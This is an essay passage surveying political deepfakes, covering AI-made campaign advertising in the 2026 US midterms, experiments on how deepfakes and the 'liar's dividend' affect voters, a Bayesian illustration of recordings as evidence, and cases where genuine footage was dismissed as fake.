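By 2026, American campaigns were openly using synthetic video of their opponents. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found only $50,000 of spending on AI-made advertisements in the 2024 election cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Spending in the 2026 cycle had reached at least $19.7 million by the end of May (Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026)) and passed $137 million in October. After the vote on 3 November, the estimate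 was at least $187 million.

The Wesleyan Media Project counts advertisements that carry an AI disclaimer, that news media or an advertising tracker have identified, or that its own staff have spotted and confirmed. It says it must be missing some. But its total also overstates spending on deepfakes, because it includes the full estimated spending on any advertisement known to contain AI-made or AI-enhanced material. New disclaimer laws may have made AI easier to find, but they can hardly explain a more than 3,000-fold increase.

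Many of the videos were obvious jokes. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, hiding in a Trojan horse with Bernie Sanders. Others looked more like real footage. Xinhua describes one in which El-Sayed laughs at cards reading "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-made advertisements about the Democrat James Talarico. PolitiFact found that they showed a lifelike Talarico in events that never happened.

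More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists from both parties told the public radio network NPR that the advertisements had not been decisive or memorable, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). This is an informed opinion, but nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without the advertisements, and a campaign that is behind may take more risks. In Texas, supporters of the Republican Ken Paxton used AI videos against John Cornyn in the primary, which Paxton won, and against Talarico in November, when Paxton lost.

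In a survey by a research centre at the University of California San Diego, 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the election. Republicans, whose side used AI most, were if anything more worried than Democrats, at 66 percent compared with 58 percent.

Voters who ask a chatbot whether a clip is real may not get much help. The Brennan Center, a legal and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves (Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

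### Studies of election deepfakes

Experiments can isolate the effect of a single fake. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger made deepfakes of the American senator Elizabeth Warren in invented scandals and compared them with audio and text versions. Nearly half of the participants believed the scandal in the video, but audio and text deceived people about as often. In the Netherlands, Tom Dobber and colleagues showed 278 people either a genuine clip of a Christian Democrat leader or a deepfake in which he jokes about the crucifixion. Those who saw the fake liked him less but did not think much worse of his party.

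A deepfake can therefore mislead people and damage a politician's reputation, at least for a short time. These studies do not show that video is a uniquely powerful way to lie, though that belief was the main reason for treating deepfakes as a new kind of threat in 2018. Everyone in the group also saw the fake in them, whereas a real forger has to find an audience.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of AI use in 2024 elections that the magazine Wired had collected. They found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used synthetic newsreaders to avoid reprisals.

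Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that in each of the 39 deceptive cases, hiring a video editor or an impersonator to make something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited an American count in which cheapfakes, which are made without AI, were seven times as common as AI-made fakes. In one cheapfake, an editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi, making him seem to predict victory for his opponent.

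They concluded, as Simon, Altay and Mercier had in 2023, that demand for misinformation matters more than supply. Four of the 78 cases were financial scams, which they distinguished from the rest because a more convincing video may well bring a swindler more money.

Their cost estimates are good evidence against the claim that AI made political forgery possible. The count is less certain, because it includes only cases that journalists noticed. Also, 2024 came before the surge in AI advertising. But most of the later videos also seem cheap to imitate with actors or ordinary editing, though the imitations would be less lifelike.

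*Don't Panic Yet*, another review for the Knight Institute, reached a similar conclusion and added that alarm about AI may itself reduce trust in democracy. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* said that people had overestimated the influence of generative AI on election results.

*Generative Propaganda*, the study based on interviews in India and Taiwan, disputes part of this reasoning. Fear of lawsuits and damaged reputations deterred its interviewees from making deceptive deepfakes more than cost or distribution did. If that is right, this restraint could weaken wherever attack videos become normal and their makers face no consequences, as may be happening in the United States.

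The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and sexual images as well documented, although data on how common and serious it is remain limited. The report describes the use of AI to manipulate opinion as real but not yet widespread.

### What makes a recording trustworthy

The early warnings also included a forecast that recordings would lose their value as evidence even if few fakes succeeded. The philosopher Regina Rini developed this idea in 2020 in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*. Most of what people know about public life comes from what others tell them, and Rini argued that recordings keep this testimony honest in two ways. If a minister denies having made a remark, a recording can show that she did. And because anyone might be recording, people are more careful to tell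 the truth. If deepfakes make every recording doubtful, both effects weaken.

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), Joshua Habgood-Coote replied that recordings never had this power by themselves. People have altered photographs since the nineteenth century. Viewers could still rely on many pictures because photographers, editors and courts had rules about how to make and use them, and punished those who broke the rules. On this view, deepfakes are one more reason to maintain such rules, and better detection software is only a small part of the answer.

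An invented example shows what each of them has right. Suppose a newspaper receives a clip of a minister taking a bribe. Beforehand, the editor thought there was a 10 percent chance that he was corrupt. If he took the bribe, there is a 20 percent chance that someone filmed it and sent in the clip. If he didn't, and forgery takes a film studio, the chance that such a clip arrives is only 0.1 percent. The probability that he is guilty is then

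(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 96 percent.

If anyone can make the clip at home, and the chance of receiving a forgery rises to 5 percent, the same calculation gives

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 31 percent.

This is Rini's worry, since the clip looks the same but proves much less. Now suppose that the newspaper looks for the person who filmed it. It finds a credible witness with the original file for half of all genuine clips, but for only 2 percent of forgeries. If it finds one here, the probability rises to

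(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.02) ≈ 92 percent.

Such checks can restore most of a recording's value, as Habgood-Coote argues, but they take time and money, and somebody has to be willing to come forward. A bystander's video of police violence was useful partly because viewers did not need to know or trust the bystander. If a clip now needs an institution to vouch for it, the people Paris and Donovan had worried about, who have no expert to call, lose the most.

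Some evidence suggests that fakes make people unsure without convincing them. In a study published in 2020, Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed 2,005 people in Britain versions of BuzzFeed's Obama video. Only about 16 percent believed that the insult to Trump in the video really came from Obama. But about 36 percent of those who saw a version without Jordan Peele's explanation of the trick were uncertain, compared with 28 percent of those who saw the explanation. The uncertain viewers also trusted news on social media less.

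### Testing the liar's dividend

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians gain by calling a true story false. They ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a reply, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another accused the politician's opponents. In four of the experiments, a comparison group saw no reply.

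When participants had read about the scandal, replies that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, and replies that blamed opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44 percent of those who saw no reply were unwilling to support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw one. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat less hostile.

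Two of the experiments also showed the scandals on video, with a reply that called the video a deepfake. Three of the four tests found no significant benefit. In the fourth, run in November 2022 just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. More people had heard of deepfakes by then, but the timing may also have mattered, because people rally more readily to their own party around an election. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, the researchers limited their conclusion about video to the time of writing.

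The remaining experiment compared the reply about uncertainty with an apology and with a plain denial, again for written scandals. Crying misinformation did 0.10 standard deviations better than apologising, but not significantly better than denying the story, which politicians could always do. Schiff and colleagues note that plain denials may have become more effective now that people distrust so much of what they read. Still, their results give little support to the idea that deepfakes had given liars a large new advantage by 2022, especially as the dividend was clearest for text, which people could fake long before machine learning.

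A later German experiment, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026), found a liar's dividend for video as well. In early 2024, 182 people, mostly students, watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words in a speech, along with the claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the first politician's leadership at 4.39 after the false statement and 2.97 after the apology, and the second's at 4.07 and 3.01.

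Every group in the experiment saw a reply, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from the lie helping and how much from the apology hurting. A politician who apologises for being drunk confirms the accusation. The researchers' analysis suggests that the apology accounts for more of the gap, because only about a sixth of the effect came through a stronger belief that the video was fake. Their participants also knew less about the politicians than American voters might. But Grohmann and colleagues did find that the lie made people more inclined to think that a genuine video was manipulated.

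### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

In 2017, Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape, and other politicians made similar denials. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, dismissed pictures of police violence in Catalonia as "fake photos", and Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings of his own insults "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed them. Politicians can now make the more specific claim that such evidence is a deepfake.

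In April 2023 an opponent released two recordings in which Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, the finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, seemed to accuse members of his own party of corruption. He called both fabricated. Experts who examined the recordings for the magazine Rest of World could not settle whether the first was genuine, but they agreed that the second was. Thiaga Rajan lost the finance ministry within weeks but stayed in the government, so his denial may have helped him a little or not at all.

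Donald Trump has used the excuse about other people's pictures as well as his own. In August 2024 he claimed that his opponent, Kamala Harris, had used AI to invent a crowd at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people were there and many filmed it. In September 2025 he said that a video of somebody throwing a bag from a White House window was probably AI, after his staff had told reporters that it showed maintenance work. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

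Ordinary people with nothing to hide also make the accusation. John Twomey and colleagues studied 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war in Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation they found was users calling real footage fake. Because the researchers searched for tweets about deepfakes, their results do not show how common such doubts were among everyone following the war.

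Courts have the time and the power to check whether a recording is genuine. In 2023 the family of a driver who died in a Tesla wanted to use recorded statements by Elon Musk about the car's driving software. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, and argued that Musk, as a famous man, was often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called this argument "deeply troubling" because it could let any famous person escape responsibility for what they said in public. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

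Another Californian judge, Victoria Kolakowski, had the opposite problem in September 2025. The plaintiffs in a housing dispute submitted a video of a witness whose face was blurred and whose expressions kept repeating. Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case. The forgery was poor, so the case gives little reason to think that judges would detect a better one.
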